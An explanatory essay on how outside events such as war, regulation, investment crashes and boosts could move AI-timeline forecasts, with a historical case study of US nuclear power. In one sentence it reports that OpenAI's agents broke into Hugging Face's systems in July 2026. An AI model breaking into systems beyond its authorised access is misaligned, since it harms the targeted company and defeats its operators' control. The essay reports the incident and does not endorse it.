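# How politics, war, money and public opinion could delay or speed up the arrival of advanced AI

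## What sets the date of advanced AI, and what can outside events change?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming or outperforming top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Most timeline research extrapolates technical trends, such as growth in computing capacity, improvements in methods and rising test scores. Many published forecasts assume that laws, wars, financial crashes, lawsuits and state programmes will not affect these trends. But these outside events can change the date, because the trends depend on chip shipments and loans.

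### Milestones and forecasts

Every timeline needs a milestone, a level of capability defined precisely enough that people could agree on when it arrived. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has defined several in detail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Another milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The older term "artificial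 general intelligence" (AGI) has no settled meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's list of forecasts, uses it for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

These forecasters spread probability over many years rather than naming a single date. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Eli Lifland's dates for the same three points were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their 50% dates, or medians, are about two years apart, while their 90% dates are about forty years apart. A long tail of late dates pulls the mean (the probability-weighted average date) well past the median. Lifland's 10% chance of a date after October 2070 makes his mean at least four years later than it would be if he placed that 10% at his median. A forecast that allows some chance that the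 milestone never arrives has no mean date.

Rare outside events mostly affect the tail of a forecast. For example, a hypothetical forecast might spread the arrival of advanced AI evenly over the ten years from 2028 to 2037. Adding a 10% chance of a war that delays everything by twenty years moves the median by less than seven months, from the start of 2033 to the middle of that year. The mean moves by two years, and the date by which arrival is 95% likely moves from mid-2037 to 2053. The estimated delay from the risk of war therefore depends on which measure is used.

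Both AI Futures forecasts are conditional. The August dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down substantially. They provide a baseline for measuring the effect of outside events, but that baseline has changed quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Its findings led all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and to put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at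 somewhat under 50%. A six-month delay caused by an outside event is small compared with these revisions, so it would be hard to see in the forecasts.

### The inputs to progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents, data, human labour and compute among the inputs to AI research. Compute is the capacity, in chips, data centres and power, to train, test and run models. Research uses these inputs to produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Those methods then become an input to the next model. Developers need money for nearly all of these inputs.

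Forecasters often combine compute and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer's compute grows fourfold in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need and when developers will have it. If an event stops the supply of new chips, methods can still become more efficient, but how much is disputed because researchers need chips to test ideas. Astral Codex Ten predicts a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. One of its reasons for later dates is that algorithmic progress may depend on compute more than it had previously assumed.

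Different events reach different inputs:

| Input | Events that can reduce it | Events that can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Export controls, war over Taiwan, refused power permits | State building programmes, faster permits |
| Algorithmic progress | A pause, limits on research compute, secrecy between companies | Rivalry, publication, theft of methods |
| Data | Copyright suits, owners closing their archives | Rulings that permit training, state data |
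| Skilled people | War, visa limits, transfers to other work | State recruitment, open immigration |
| Money | An investment crash, revenue lost to blocked products | Government funds, fear of falling behind |

The inputs can partly replace one another, so losing some of one delays advanced AI less than it would if nothing could replace it. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that AI labour has become an input comparable in importance to compute and human labour.

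METR's study of Anthropic supports that. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. If so, a rule that restricts how a company may use its own unreleased models also slows research, whatever the rule's purpose. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

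### Two yardsticks of pace

To say that an event slowed AI, one needs a measure of how fast AI was going. Forecasters lean mainly on two.

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's capability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task in a suite, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. It runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

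In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. By May the suite had run short of hard tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The results are therefore a better guide to how fast the time horizon is growing, doubling about every four months, than to its current length.

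The pace at which AI time horizons grow is also more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the time humans need for each task affects METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that take humans eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only 5 and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although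 both are tenfold gains.

The main weakness is that the tasks cover only self-contained work that a program can score. In the November update METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. OpenAI's figures from its own research also suggest that models do worse on real work. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on real research was therefore probably a few hours, at a time when models had already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's older suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He has a good case that models are less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest, but they are improving quickly there too. In March OpenAI's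 agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that today's models can be compared with far weaker ones that would score zero on today's tests (Epoch AI, 2025). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the step-by-step "reasoning" training that appeared at that time. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own version of the index.

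An ECI point has no meaning outside the scale, and no score corresponds to an Automated Coder. The value of a point may also change from year to year, since Lifland and colleagues infer that each new point has lately increased research speed more than the last. Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range covers half a year of progress, so a delay of two or three months could easily go undetected.

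### Four ways to move a date

An outside event can delay AI progress by a fixed amount of time. Work stops, then resumes at its old speed, and every later advance comes later by the length of the stop.

An outside event can lower the growth rate, and the resulting delay depends on how far off the milestone was. A milestone 28 ECI points away would arrive in two years at 14 points a year. If the event cut the pace to 6 points a year, it would take four years and eight months, and a milestone twice as distant would be delayed by twice as much. Rates do change on this scale. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, although that acceleration roughly coincided with a technical change, the rise of reasoning models.

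A lasting ceiling holds capability below some level for as long as somebody enforces it. It postpones milestones above that level indefinitely, without changing the dates of those below it. A legal limit on the compute used in a training run is an imperfect ceiling, because better methods keep getting more capability from the permitted amount. In practice, it may act more like a lower growth rate.

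Lastly, an event can change who leads in AI with little effect on when advanced AI first arrives anywhere in the world. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A slowdown that affects only the United States could therefore delay the first arrival by as little as that gap, if developers elsewhere can keep up their pace without a leader to learn from.

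The length of a halt can differ greatly from the delay it causes. Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, with half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from chips and half from methods. Without a halt, the milestone arrives in three years. Now suppose a one-year halt begins after the first year.

- If all work stops, including construction and research, arrival slips to year four, a delay of 12 months.
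- If only the training of new models stops, while companies keep installing chips and research on methods runs at half speed, the halt year still yields three-quarters of a normal year's growth. The delay is three months.
- If the halt frightens investors and growth afterwards runs at half the old rate, the remaining distance takes four years where it would have taken two. The delay is three years.
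- If the halt binds only the leader, and a rival seven months behind keeps its pace, the delay is seven months and the rival gets there first.

The numbers are invented, and the second case leaves out the time a training run takes. How much progress accumulates unused during a halt is an empirical question. But in these examples, the same nominal twelve-month halt delayed advanced AI by anywhere from three months to three years.

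### Capability, release and use

All these dates mark when an AI can do something, perhaps only inside the company that trained it. Release comes later, and wide use later still. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. A rule that delays releases would also make progress appear to slow by public measures, even if the laboratories had not slowed.

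Astral Codex Ten uses "the diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing at least half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts under three years and a 50% chance that it lasts under ten. Regulation accounts for much of the probability of a gap longer than three years and almost all of the probability of one longer than ten. These are one person's guesses, with the roughly twenty-year spread of the personal computer as the main precedent, but the reasoning is sound. A licensing rule for AI doctors delays their use but does little directly to slow the training of the next model. It can slow training indirectly, because companies earn no revenue from products they aren't allowed to sell, and revenue helps to pay for data centres.

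Outside events often affect several inputs at once, and in opposite directions. A ban on chip sales to a country reduces its compute, but also gives its engineers a reason to find methods that need fewer chips and its government a reason to fund chip factories. A war can deter private investors while increasing government funding. In a smaller case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's safety research grew markedly faster after OpenAI responded to the incident. Its documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved across. Those who moved were no longer available for their earlier projects, though their work may also remove obstacles to a later release. Whether such an event delays a milestone on balance depends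 largely on which input is scarcest at the time. Losing researchers, for example, causes little delay if the remaining ones were already waiting for chips.

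## How do forecasters put interruptions and boosts into their models?

Forecasters can exclude outside events and say so, use judgment to adjust a model's output, multiply the chances of avoiding each event, or change an input such as compute and recalculate the date. Forecasts made in these ways estimate different things, so two people who are equally worried about war can publish dates that are years apart.

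### Leaving events out

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast when milestones would arrive if developers went as fast as is technically feasible, because it finds that more informative than guessing how likely various levels of slowdown are. It admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had thought little about the matter, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Part of any change between the April and August medians could therefore come from the new condition rather than new evidence.

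The rule has two advantages. A reader who thinks war is more likely than the forecasters do can take the conditional dates and add a separate estimate of the delay. And anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if nobody did, which they can't learn from a forecast that already allows for a likely slowdown.

But a conditional forecast still contains assumptions about the outside world. The AI Futures Project's model uses projections of future compute, which depend on how much investors are expected to spend. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, said in August that these projections dated from the previous December and that he had since become more optimistic about spending on data centres. An investment crash would reduce the compute available without changing what is technically feasible, and it's unclear whether the forecast's condition rules out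 such a crash.

Trends also include the effects of past disruptions. METR's series of time horizons begins in 2019, so it covers the COVID-19 pandemic and the chip shortage that followed. Anyone who extends that trend and then lowers the forecast for an ordinary recession or supply problem may be counting the same kind of disruption twice. Only events worse or more frequent than those in the trend period justify a further correction.

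### Adjusting by judgment

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, tried to go beyond a conditional forecast. It estimated when a company would first have a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic ran two technical models, then each gave an all-things-considered forecast that accounted for the models' results and other influences, such as geopolitics and the economy.

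Eli Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, and his final median was 2030. Nikola Jurkovic's models both gave 2027, and his final median was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used only the later of the two models and got 2032, and their final median was 2033. All the final medians were one to three years later than the models' medians.

Lifland and Jurkovic did not divide the adjustment among its causes, so those one to three years can't be read as the expected delay from wars and regulation. Lifland has since described his adjustment as mainly a response to unknown flaws in the model, and he thinks it was right. One such flaw, a coding error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development, changed the model's median by about nine months. Outside events may account for only a small part of Lifland's shift. Confusingly, a chart on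 the same page showed forecasts that assumed no pandemic, no nuclear war, no government or voluntary slowdown and no serious disruption of supply.

Forecasters still adjust their forecasts in this way, but now only for technical doubts. In August 2026, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland again moved his dates later, citing possible model errors and shortages of training data.

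Forecasters keep using judgment because it can take account of things that nobody has measured. But nobody can check a single total that covers both a possible bug and a possible war, and later changes to these forecasts don't help to separate the two. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that all three *AI 2027* forecasters it tracked moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. Technical evidence drove at least some of those changes, which were large enough to hide a modest revision of the risk of war.

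A written scenario is easier to check because it predicts particular events. *AI 2027* described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritising the acquisition of compute by about mid-2026. By August the AI Futures Project had concluded that this had probably not happened. It also estimated that overall AI progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The missing Chinese programme doesn't explain the slower progress, since the scenario's leading company was American, but readers can at least see which prediction about government action failed.

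### Multiplying the chances of survival

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a separate probability for each kind of interruption. They wrote the essay for a competition about the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, which is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took this to mean that such AI must be cheap and widely deployed by then, including in robots, which is a much harder milestone than an Automated Coder.

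Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the probabilities together. Five conditions concern algorithms, learning speed, running costs, robots, and the production of chips and power. The probabilities for these five multiply to about 1.1%. The other five concern derailment, their term for an event that stops the milestone from arriving by the deadline when it was otherwise on course.

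| Possible cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 deadline | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 deadline | Basis of the 2043 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% | A guess |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% | A guess; early AGIs might advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | 90% | 40% chance of severe war, 75% chance that it causes a long enough delay |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% | 5% risk from natural pandemics, 5% from engineered ones |
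| Economic depression | 95% | 98% | 10% chance of a depression, 50% chance that it causes a long enough delay |
| All five | 38% | 72% | Product of the rows above |

Multiplying 1.1% by 38% gives the essay's final answer of 0.4%. Removing all five outside events would raise that only to 1.1%, so its extreme conclusion rests mainly on technical estimates, such as a 16% chance that running costs fall far enough. The 62% chance of derailment is the relevant figure for the effect of outside events.

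That 62% is the chance of missing the 2043 deadline, not the chance that AI is stopped. A two-year interruption to a project due in 2042 therefore counts the same as a permanent ban. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive in the last five years, when even a short delay would be decisive. With a deadline of 2100, the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% to 72%, largely because the world would have time to recover from a halt lasting decades. Their figures can't be converted into a delay in years without assumptions about how long each event lasts.

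Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially. One rough way to do this is to assume the same risk every year. A 62% risk over twenty years is then just under 5% a year, or about 22% over five years. But the risk may rise as transformative AGI gets closer, because they argue that rivals will have more reason to attack and governments more reason to regulate.

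Another objection is that the events are correlated. A war or a pandemic, for example, might cause a depression. If these events tend to happen together, more possible futures avoid all of them. If they overlapped as much as the five figures allow, 70% of futures would avoid derailment instead of 38%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that each probability already assumes success at the earlier steps, so multiplying them doesn't require the events to be independent. They suggest that a reader who thinks several conditions are strongly correlated should keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Their answer is mathematically correct, but they mostly derived the risks of war, pandemic and depression separately, without asking how avoiding a major war changes the risk of a depression.

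The conditioning raises harder problems. The forecasters' estimate for war depends heavily on Taiwan, which made nearly all advanced AI chips when they wrote. But one of the earlier conditions is a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably put more factories elsewhere and make Taiwan less critical. When a critic pointed this out, the forecasters conceded that they might have relied too much on the current distribution of factories. Similarly, strict regulation would probably slow research and chip production too, so a world in which both have gone well is less likely to have strict regulation.

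The same critic asked when derailment was supposed to occur. If the technical conditions have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, the critic argued, then in the cases where they are met, this would usually happen just before the deadline, leaving little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. The authors replied that derailments come earlier: they first estimate the chance of success with no derailment, then the chance that nothing derails a world that was otherwise on course. That answers the question about timing but is hard to reconcile with their reasons for expecting more wars, several of which depend on AGI already existing in an expensive form. They expect a long interval between expensive and cheap AGI, and war could break out during it, but those reasons should raise only the part of the risk that falls in that interval.

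Their calculation leaves out boosts, and this omission has the largest effect on the result. Suppose an international race, an economic boom, and breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI each have a 5% chance of helping a project meet a deadline it would otherwise have missed. The chance of at least one doing so is 14%, which raises the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to more than 14%. If each boost has only a 1% chance, the result is still about 3%. They accepted that including boosts gives much higher numbers and said it was reasonable to include them.

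These boost figures are probably too high, at least given the paper's other estimates. If the technical chance of meeting the deadline really is 1%, then in most scenarios where AI misses the deadline, it does so by many years, and a boom that brings the date forward by two years would change few of those outcomes. Even so, adding only obstacles to a forecast will always push it later. A boost, like an interruption, matters more when more of the possible arrival dates are close to the deadline.

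### Changing an input

A forecaster can also estimate how an event affects a particular input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the growth of AI time horizons follows the growth of compute. Growth rates below are measured on a logarithmic scale, so two doublings count as twice as much growth as one. The paper's argument has four steps.

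1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, here counting only the compute used for training. If 1% more of it lengthens the horizon by ε%, then the horizon's growth rate is ε times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
2. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so efficiency (A) improves faster when there is more experimental compute (E). New ideas also get harder to find as methods improve. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to E^λ / A^β, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.
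3. If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency settles at λ/β times its growth rate. If efficiency grew faster than that, the bottom of the fraction would outgrow the top and slow it down. If it grew more slowly, the reverse would happen.
4. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute, all three grow at the same rate.

Putting these together gives:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

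In OpenAI's data, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so in this model ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes made with nearly the same methods, so the differences in ability come mostly from compute. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the others from benchmark scores. If ε is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. Llama models of every size had been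 trained on the same text, so the researchers also adjusted for the balance between model size and training data, which raised the figure to 95%. They estimate that ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold if methods stay the same.

The lines also flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive, and two families of models from one period are a narrow basis for forecasts into the 2030s. If returns to compute really are diminishing, a compute slowdown would cause a longer delay. A slowdown delays the one-week horizon by two years in their main forecast and by seven years in a version with diminishing returns.

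Their main forecast used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025. In these, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI models reach any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen in the slow years. For the same reason, a slowdown can greatly delay a distant milestone while hardly affecting the next one.

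The method is easy to apply to other events. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, and an event halves the growth rate of compute for two years. The horizon then doubles three times in those two years instead of six. If growth then returns to its old rate but no faster, the three missing doublings take another year. Every milestone originally due a year or more after the event began therefore arrives one year late.

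To estimate the damage from a war or a chip ban, a forecaster needs to know whether it destroys chips once or keeps new ones from arriving. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, an event that destroys half of it but leaves the growth rate alone sets it back six months. If the growth rate is halved instead, compute only doubles each year. After two years it has grown fourfold rather than 16-fold, which puts it a year behind.

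The model can also separate the effect of limiting training compute from the effect of limiting experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. At that value, each type of compute contributes roughly half of the horizon's growth, so a rule that froze the size of training runs but let experiments keep growing would only roughly halve the pace of that growth.

These results depend on the strong assumption, in the main version of the model, that only experimental compute produces better methods. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation used the growth of OpenAI's human staff,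 about 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour can grow much faster.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the assumption. The growth rate of time horizons has not stayed constant since 2019, and METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, not to training compute. Progress depends less on compute than the model assumes, so the seven-year delay is probably too long if AI does much of the research. Compute would still matter, because the AIs doing the research run on chips, and a slowdown that delays better models would leave weaker ones doing that research.

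The AI Futures Project's model accounts for AI labour. Since August it has also simulated the leading company's training runs, partly so that the project can estimate the effects of policies that reduce compute.

### Mixing possible futures

A conditional forecast becomes an overall forecast once somebody attaches probabilities to the futures it leaves out. With one possible event, the calculation is:

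chance of arrival by a date = (chance of no event × chance of arrival by then without it) + (chance of the event × chance of arrival by then with it)

The AI Futures Project's published dates give only the chance that advanced AI arrives if no one deliberately slows it down. Forecasts such as those Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected help estimate the chance of war. Neither source shows how long a war would delay AI's arrival.

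Suppose a milestone is exactly five years away, and each year has a 10% chance of an interruption. The chance of no interruption in five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance of at least one is 41%. If only the first interruption causes a delay, and that delay is two years, the mean arrival date moves back by 41% of two years, or about 0.8 years. If every interruption in those five years caused a two-year delay, the mean would move back by one year.

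The median in this example doesn't move, because the milestone still has a 59% chance of arriving on time. Real forecasts are less certain about when the milestone would arrive without an interruption. If that date is equally likely to fall at any time from five to fifteen years away, and the risk of interruption still covers only the first five years, the median moves by about 0.8 years, the same as the mean. In general, a risk with a probability below one half barely moves the median of a narrow forecast but can move the median of a wide one considerably.

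The distance to the milestone matters too, because an interruption has to come before the milestone to delay it. With the same assumptions, the results are:

| Years to milestone without interruption | Chance of at least one interruption | Later mean date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2 years |
| 2 | 19% | 0.4 years |
| 5 | 41% | 0.8 years |
| 10 | 65% | 1.3 years |

Someone who expects an Automated Coder next year should therefore correct their forecast much less than someone who expects it in the mid-2030s, even if both agree on the risks in any given year.

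Boosts are added in the same way. Suppose a boost has a 5% chance of happening each year and would bring the five-year milestone forward by one year. It has a 23% chance of happening at least once before then, so it moves the mean about 0.2 years earlier and reduces the overall delay from 0.8 years to 0.6. A boost can bring forward a milestone that is one year away by at most one year, whereas an interruption could delay it by any length of time.

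For distant milestones, a boost can shift the arrival date more than a slowdown does. Halving the pace of progress for two years delays a milestone by one year, while doubling it for two years achieves four years' progress and so brings the milestone forward by two. But doubling the pace is harder than halving it, since a government can block a shipment of chips in a day but needs years to build a factory.

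A computer simulation can handle many such events at once. It generates thousands of possible futures, inserts an interruption or boost into some of them, and tallies the arrival dates. Halstead already uses a version of this for unforeseen technical bottlenecks, giving each simulated future a 25% chance of requiring at least six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. It would be easy to program wars or pauses in place of those bottlenecks, but their probabilities and the lengths of the delays would still be guesses.

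A simulation that draws each event independently would repeat the fault that critics found in the multiplied probabilities. An invasion of Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips and, in the same year, persuade governments to fund a crash programme. If the simulation draws the two independently, it will produce too few futures that contain both. A better simulation would treat "war with a state programme" and "war without one" as distinct scenarios, each with its own probability and path for compute.

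## Which past technologies were slowed or stopped by outside events?

Forecasters mostly have to guess how long an interruption to AI would last, but earlier technologies offer some evidence. Regulation, public opposition, scientists' caution or weak demand held back nuclear power, supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops, recombinant DNA, human cloning and heritable gene editing. The delays ranged from seven months to several decades. The longest affected either one part of the world or a technology that few people wanted to buy.

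### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and none from 1979 to 2003. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966–1971 | 109 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 55 |
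| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 112 |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 104 |

The number of operable reactors kept rising until 1990 because utilities finished many they had already begun. Nuclear output rose by another third between 1990 and 2003, mostly because operators kept their reactors running for more of the year. For decades, output figures alone would not have shown that orders had collapsed.

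Costs rose steeply over the same period. According to the Institute for Progress, plants begun in the late 1960s had overnight costs, which exclude interest, of $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, while plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. It also examined four standard designs separately, in case a changing mix of reactors had hidden some savings. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

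The usual explanations for the stall in nuclear power are weak demand, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, high interest rates and regulation. Weak demand fits the timing best. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, show that electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3% after the oil shocks. By the end of the decade, a plant took twelve years to build. Over that time, demand would grow 2.3-fold at 7% a year but only 1.4-fold at 3%. Utilities normally aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required. They had 27% more in 1974 and 35% more in 1975, just as orders collapsed, and at least 30% more in every year until 1984.

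The accident came too late to explain that collapse. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* blames it for halting the growth of the reactor fleet, but utilities cancelled 53 of the eventual 124 cancelled orders before 1979. The accident may have kept orders from recovering, and it probably made unfinished plants more expensive. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that reactors under construction at the time had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs were already climbing, so the accident does not account for all of that gap. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a rise of 15–20% in the year to March 1968.

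Interest rates also peaked too late, at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, to explain the ninefold rise in overnight costs, which exclude interest anyway. But high rates made each further year of construction more expensive, which increased the damage from delays.

Regulation clearly raised costs, though it's hard to say by how much. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Pielke treats this mainly as a result of changing rules, but poor management also caused some of it. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours and attributed 27% of the lost time to missing materials and tools.

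Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that safety inspections and similar interference directly caused about 30% of the increase in the cost of a nuclear plant's containment building from 1976 to 2017. The total effect of safety rules was probably larger, because safety also influenced design changes that the researchers count separately. The containment building makes up only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the plant.

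Weak demand and rising costs therefore best explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Regulation, the accident and a 1978 law help explain why they didn't start again. The law opened the market to independent power producers and left investors, rather than utility customers, with the risk of cost overruns.

Other countries responded differently to the same oil shock. France built a large nuclear fleet and now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Reactors in its main early series typically took 65 to 90 months to build, while American plants often took 150 to 200. South Korea's overnight construction costs roughly halved between 1972 and 1997 as a single state-owned company repeatedly built similar reactors. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles much of this evidence. According to the Breakthrough Institute's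 summary of the same title, the paper covers 349 reactors in seven countries and shows that rising costs are not inherent to the technology.

*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) disputes this. It points out that the French figures leave out €10 billion of construction costs and all interest, and that the Korean figures come from the national utility and have had no independent audit. These are serious objections to the cost comparison, but they don't affect the building times. South Korea has built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, so it at least avoided the American delays.

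Between 1978 and 2013, the United States did not start building any reactor that it later finished. This 35-year gap made restarting harder. The two reactors begun in 2013 cost about $35 billion, and a government review attributed their difficulties partly to a workforce that had lost its experience. The halt was never worldwide. By 2025 China was generating 62% as much nuclear electricity as the United States, up from none in the early 1990s.

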